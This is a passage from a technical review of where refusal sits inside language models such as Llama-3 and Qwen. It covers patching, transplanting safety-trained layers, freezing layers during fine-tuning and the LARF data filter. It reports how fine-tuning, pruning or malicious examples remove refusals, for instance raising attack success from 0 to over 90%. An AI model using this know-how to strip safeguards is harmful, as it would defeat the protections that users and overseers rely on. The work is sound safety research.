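One further test is resample ablation, which here swaps P's write between matched harmful and harmless requests. Another is freezing Q, which means skipping P while holding Q's write at its value from the intact run, so that Q can't respond to the loss. The toy circuits give these results:

| Circuit | P's harmless write in a harmful request | P's harmful write in a harmless request | Skip P and freeze Q, harmful request |
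|---|---|---|---|
| Two writers | 3, refuses | 3, refuses | 3, refuses |
| Main layer and backup | 3, refuses | 3, refuses | 0, answers |
| Detector and writer | 0, answers | 3, refuses | 3, refuses |
| Support layer and writer | 3, refuses | 0, answers | 3, refuses |

Each row is now different. Swapping writes identifies the support layer, because its write is the same on both requests, so neither swap changes anything. Freezing exposes the backup, which would otherwise hide the loss of the main layer. In both redundant circuits, P's information is sufficient but not necessary for refusal, so a study that only removes information will tend to miss such layers.

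*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the size of such an effect. With M again as the refusal margin,

share = [M(patched) − M(harmful)] / [M(harmless) − M(harmful)]

A share of 0 means that the swap had no effect on the output, and 1 means that the model responded as if the request were harmless. Replacing the whole residual stream at every position would give 1 at every layer, because from there on the model would be processing the harmless request. Swapping only what one layer adds to the stream, or the stream at a few positions, avoids this.

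*From Detection to Refusal* swapped the outputs of attention heads that detect harm between matched harmful and neutral prompts in six models, and measured how strongly later "refusal heads" wrote along the refusal direction. In five models, the swap had a clear effect both ways. Putting the neutral output into a harmful prompt removed 19.5% to 34.6% of the difference in refusal writing between the two kinds of prompt, and the reverse swap produced 39.4% to 70.6% of it. This is good evidence that the detecting heads feed the refusal heads. The reverse swap had the larger effect, as we would expect if the refusal heads have several sources of information about harm, though the results would look similar if the refusal heads' response levels off at high values. Either way, the detecting heads can't be the only source, because most of the difference remained when their output on harmful prompts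 was replaced with the neutral one.

Freezing requires a choice as well. A detector affects refusal only through later layers, so freezing all of them would hide its effect completely, as happens in the table. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalization, or using path patching, in which a changed write reaches only selected later components. To find out whether layer 13 compensates for the loss of layer 12, for example, one could skip layer 12 twice, once with layer 13 free to respond and once with its write frozen:

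compensation by layer 13 = M(13 free) − M(13 frozen)

For the main layer and its backup, this gives 3 − 0 = 3. In a real model, the frozen write was computed from a different residual stream, so the combination of the two may be unlike anything that occurred in training. Repeating the test on harmless prompts and with other layers frozen would show how much of the difference comes from that mismatch.

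## Checking a located layer by transplanting and freezing it

If layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3 produce its refusals, copying them into a model without safety training should make that model refuse more. Freezing them while the rest of Llama-3 is trained further should preserve its refusals. Transplant experiments suggest that the first half of Llama models matters more than the second, but also that no small block of layers is enough. In freezing experiments, keeping the block fixed protects refusal surprisingly well, though this is weaker evidence that refusal sits there than it seems.

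### Copying safety-trained weights into a base model

A transplant needs two models with the same architecture, only one of which has had safety training. The researcher copies some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model and counts how many more requests that model then refuses.

Li and colleagues copied layers 16–31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the base model, Llama-3-8B. On 100 malicious questions, the answers became more coherent and detailed, and their average score from GPT-4o rose from 1.88 to 3.19 out of 5, but the model showed no tendency to refuse. Copying the first half, which includes the safety layers, gave a score of only 2.03. This fits the researchers' view that later layers handle meaning and output. However, they don't report how often the model with the first half refused, which is needed to test their safety layers. The quality score can't replace a refusal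 rate, because a one-line refusal contains little detail and might score as badly as a poor answer.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari report that number for a close relative of Llama-3, along with many other transplants. They used two pairs of models:

- The Qwen pair is RealSafe-R1-7B, whose safety training used about 15,000 examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both have 28 layers.
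- The Llama pair is saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers. This match may be looser, because saferlhf_ultra_sft comes from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B. If the other model is the plain pretrained version, the transplanted weights also carry Meta's own chat and safety training.

They took harmful prompts from three benchmarks (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench) and kept up to 30 from each that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered. A count of 30 therefore means a transplant brought over every refusal. They checked all the answers by hand, which avoids the errors of phrase lists. They also repeated the Qwen experiments on a separate set of 100 harmful prompts, filtered the same way.

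| Refusals of harmful prompts | All attention | All MLPs | First half | Second half | MLPs of layers 8–11 | Next-best MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 19 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen, SGXSTest (30) | 2 | 17 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen, AdvBench (30) | 10 | 27 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen, larger set (100) | 8 | 61 | 24 | 44 | 13 | 11 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 21 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
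| Llama, SGXSTest (30) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench (30) | 0 | 17 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Copying all the MLPs restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying all the attention modules. But going by the models' published dimensions, the MLPs also have about four times as many weights as the attention modules in Llama-3.1-8B, and about seven times as many in the Qwen model. So the MLPs carry more refusal in total, though the comparison doesn't show that they carry more per weight.

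In the Llama pair, the first half restored 30 of the 90 refusals and the second half restored 2. This agrees with the transplant by Li and colleagues and supports the view that the important layers are in the first half of Llama models. In the Qwen pair, however, the second half did at least as well as the first on every benchmark, and on the larger set it restored nearly twice as many refusals.

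### How far ahead layers 8–11 are

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. Starting from the base model, they added one block at a time, always choosing the one that gave the most refusals. The block of layers 8–11 was chosen first in all six searches (two model pairs on three benchmarks each). This seems to match the rescaling results well, since it is the only one of Llama's eight blocks entirely within layers 6–12.

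However, layers 8–11 led by at most one refusal on any of the three benchmarks and by only two on the larger set. On SGXSTest, they tied with four other blocks in the Qwen pair, and no single block restored any refusals in the Llama pair. Zong and colleagues broke such ties by counting safe answers that weren't refusals.

Leads this small are within the noise, as their over-refusal results show. They tested the models from each search on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. All three searches end with the same model, because the order no longer matters once all seven Qwen blocks have been added. Yet this model refused 3, 3 and 6 of the prompts in the three tests. The randomness in how it generates text presumably explains the difference.

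Even an untouched base model would probably refuse a few of the filtered prompts, because it may refuse a prompt it answered once before. Zong and colleagues don't report how many. On the larger set, copying the first five layers, the middle five, the last five or all the attention modules led to 8 refusals in each case. If the untouched model would also refuse about 8, layers 8–11 added only about 5 refusals.

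Even so, layers 8–11 probably carry more refusal than the average block, though perhaps not much more, because the searches agreed on them. If all blocks were equally good and the searches were independent, the four searches without ties would choose the same block about once in 450 times. They aren't fully independent, because several use the same models, but layers 8–11 also came first in the larger set. Layer 13, which LARF selected in Llama-3.1, is in the next block (12–15), which restored no refusals in the Llama pair.

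Copying the MLPs also transferred over-refusal. In the Qwen pair, copying all of them made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for attention and 1 for the MLPs of layers 8–11. These rates don't give a meaningful refusal gap, because the researchers filtered the harmless prompts in much the same way as the harmful ones. A perfect copy of the safety-trained model would refuse nearly everything in both sets, so its gap would be close to zero.

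### Blocks that work only together

The next table shows the number of refusals after each step of the six searches. Numbers in brackets are refusals of harmless prompts from the same benchmark, where the researchers tested them. The harmless sets have 30 prompts for the Qwen pair, but only 5 (TwinPrompt) and 18 (SGXSTest) for the Llama pair.

| Blocks copied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
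| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 7 (0) | 11 (1) | 16 (2) | 17 (2) | 21 (5) | 24 (9) | 19 (11) | |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 3 (0) | 6 (2) | 9 (4) | 13 (3) | 17 (7) | 18 (8) | 17 (8) | |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 10 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 27 | |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 (0) | 4 (0) | 7 (0) | 12 (0) | 11 (0) | 10 (0) | 12 (0) | 21 (0) |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 2 (0) | 2 (2) | 8 (1) | 4 (0) | 4 (3) |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |

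In five of the six searches, adding a safety-trained block lowered the number of refusals at some point. Zong and colleagues conclude that the blocks' effects don't simply add up, and that a selection of blocks can work better than the full set. With six blocks, for instance, the Qwen model refused 24 harmful and 9 harmless prompts from TwinPrompt, while with all seven it refused 19 harmful and 11 harmless ones.

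The evidence for harmful additions is fairly weak. Most of the drops are of a single prompt, and only two are larger (24 to 19 and 8 to 4). The search method also makes a drop at the end more likely. Each earlier step keeps the block that scores best on these same prompts, so chance partly inflates the running total. The last step has only one block left, so its score gets no such boost from selection. On the larger set, the last block lowered refusals from 64 to 61, which could easily be chance.

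The evidence that blocks depend on each other is much stronger. In the Llama pair, copying the eight blocks one at a time restored a total of 3 refusals on TwinPrompt and 1 on AdvBench, while copying them together restored 21 and 17. The safety-trained model had refused all 30 SGXSTest prompts, but copying each half of the network alone restored only 2 refusals, so at least 26 depended on both halves.

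One explanation is that many blocks each push the model a little towards refusing, and no single push is large enough. Another is that they form a chain, like the detector and writer in the toy circuits, where neither layer can cause a refusal without the other. Measuring the refusal margin after each single transplant would help distinguish the two, because the margin should rise a little each time if there are many small pushes, but stay flat in a chain until the model has both parts.

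A transplant can also find only layers that training changed. Suppose the base model already detects harm at layer 5, and safety training only changes later layers so that they produce a refusal when harm is detected. Copying layer 5 would then change nothing, even though refusal depends on it. Zong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit when they write that their experiments show where safety-relevant information is stored, but not how the model computes with it.

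### Freezing the block during further training

Fine-tuning a chat model (training it further on new data) can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by freezing the safety layers, keeping their weights fixed while the other layers trained. For comparison, they also froze only the layers before the safety layers, or only those after them. The table gives the share of 520 malicious questions that each model answered after training on 1,000 ordinary examples.

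| Model and safety layers | Before training | Safety layers frozen | Nothing frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 6–12 | 5.77% | 9.62% | 44.42% | 59.42% | 37.31% |
| Llama-2, 6–14 | 1.35% | 2.88% | 10.58% | 33.65% | 13.65% |
| gemma, 6–11 | 3.27% | 5.58% | 18.27% | 19.42% | 19.81% |
| Phi-3, 11–15 | 0.77% | 7.12% | 40.00% | 34.04% | 35.12% |

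Freezing the safety layers kept most of the refusals in all four models, apparently without preventing the models from learning. On a measure of word overlap with the reference answers, Llama-3 scored 0.285 with those layers frozen and 0.277 with nothing frozen.

The position of the frozen layers matters. In gemma, the three frozen regions were the same size, six layers each, and only freezing the safety layers gave any protection. In Llama-3, freezing the 19 layers after the block protected the model much less than freezing the 7 layers inside it.

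These controls don't test where the block starts and ends, because Li and colleagues froze all the layers on one side of it rather than a block of equal length two or three layers away. They say that freezing only part of the safety layers protects less than freezing all of them, but give no numbers. They also report one figure per setting, without the spread over repeated training runs, although most of the differences in Llama-3 are too large for this to matter much.

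Freezing the early layers made both Llama models answer malicious questions more often than freezing nothing did. The remaining layers may have had to change more to fit the new data. Freezing a layer also affects what the others learn, so the result doesn't measure that layer alone.

### Losing refusals while the block stays the same

Li and colleagues also mixed malicious examples into the 1,000 ordinary ones. With 50 malicious examples, Phi-3 answered 8.1% of the malicious questions if its safety layers were frozen and 59.4% if they were not. With 200, Phi-3 answered 78.8% and 98.8%, and Llama-2 answered 68.3% and 93.5%.

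The frozen layers had the same weights as in the original model, which refused almost everything. Keeping those weights is therefore not enough to keep the refusals. Training may have changed the earlier layers so that the frozen block receives different input, or the later layers so that they override its output.

Freezing smaller parts of a model has worked less well. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Boyi Wei and colleagues looked for the weights and low-rank parts of weight matrices that matter most for safety. According to Zong and colleagues, these made up about 3% of the weights. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90% with little loss of general ability, but freezing them during fine-tuning protected the model only against minor changes. Boyi Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates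 new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

Li and colleagues repeated this test on their own four models. They froze the neurons that the method identified, in the same proportion as the weights in their safety layers. After training on ordinary data, Llama-3 answered 43.65% of malicious questions, almost the same share as with nothing frozen. Li and colleagues suggest that the scattered neurons include some that deal with meaning more than safety.

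Scattered freezing also leaves trainable weights at every depth, so the model could learn a replacement beside each frozen neuron. Freezing a block of whole layers leaves no trainable weights inside it. But this can't be the full explanation, because Li, Su and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yiran Zhao and colleagues in which freezing neurons did preserve safety. The studies chose their neurons differently, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over the function of a frozen region.

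When freezing fails, the researchers didn't necessarily freeze the wrong place. The weights that Boyi Wei and colleagues identified were important to the original model, but fine-tuning still bypassed them.

Successful freezing is also ambiguous, because the middle layers may be the easiest place to weaken refusal even if the model decides to refuse somewhere else. Fine-tuning tends to change whichever weights reduce its error fastest, and the rescaling results suggest that small changes to the middle layers have a large effect on refusal. With those layers frozen, fine-tuning could still weaken refusal through other layers, but more slowly. This would explain why the frozen block protected Phi-3 well against 50 malicious examples but badly against 200.

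### Flagging training data with one layer

Li, Li and colleagues used their single located layer for a different purpose. LARF looks for examples in ordinary fine-tuning data that will weaken a model's refusals, so that developers can remove them before training. It works like this:

1. Take 100 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and with a harmful answer.
2. Record the vector after the located layer at the last token of each example. Average the vectors for the refusals and, separately, those for the harmful answers.
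3. Record the same vector for every example in the fine-tuning data.
4. Score each example by its cosine similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the refusal average.

In a test on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, the scores predicted which data would damage refusal. Before training on any of these examples, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 9.5% of requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The rate was 35.5% after training on the 1,000 examples with the highest scores, 15.0% after training on 1,000 random examples, and 0% after training on the 1,000 with the lowest scores.

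The benefit was smaller when they used LARF as intended, to remove the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from a set of 10,000. Compared with removing 2,000 at random, this lowered the rate of harmful answers on another benchmark by 4 to 6 percentage points in four of the nine combinations of model and task. In the other five, the difference was less than one point.

To check their choice of layer, Li, Li and colleagues repeated the data selection for Llama-3 with the vectors from each layer from 11 to 31. The data selected with layer 13's vectors was the most damaging on all three of their safety benchmarks. This is a good comparison because it tests layer 13 against 20 others, but it leaves out layers 0 to 10, as did the search that chose layer 13.

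It also does not test where refusal happens, since LARF could read the useful information from the residual stream at layer 13 even if layer 8 had written it.

The scores may also depend partly on the format of the answers. Among the 1,000 examples that scored highest for Llama-3, 516 had answers in list form, compared with an average of 276 per thousand in Alpaca. Their answers averaged 354 tokens, against 138 for Alpaca as a whole. The lowest-scoring thousand had 4 lists and averaged 47 tokens. Harmful answers are often longer than refusals, so LARF's two reference sets probably differ in length as well as safety. Li, Li and colleagues suspect that long, point-by-point answers interrupt a model's habit of refusing briefly. If so, layer 13 might be the layer that best detects that format. Repeating the comparison with answers of equal length and style would test this.

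### Editing a layer and locating a behaviour

Researchers who study how language models store facts also often check a claimed location by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues call this step reasonable but say it has led to misleading interpretations. A successful edit doesn't show that the component was necessary for the change, that it was the best one to edit, or that edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger.

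Hase and colleagues compared editing with causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and restores the normal state at one layer to see how well the right answer recovers. The layer where tracing placed a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit. This makes sense if a fact passes through many layers, since an edit at any of them could change the final answer.

Wei Zhao's group saw a similar result for refusal in Mistral-7B. Editing layer 13 worked nearly as well as editing layer 4, although their deletion search had not selected layer 13.

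The freezing experiment by Li and colleagues gives somewhat stronger evidence than a single successful edit, because they also froze other layers and found much less protection. They didn't test whether protection increases with the strength of the rescaling result. Llama-3 has 26 contiguous blocks of seven layers. One could freeze each block in turn, fine-tune on the same ordinary data, and compare the refusals kept with the rise in refusals when the same block is amplified. If the blocks ranked similarly on both measures, rescaling would at least predict where freezing helps. If many blocks protected the model about as well as layers 6–12, the success of freezing would be weak evidence of where refusal is.
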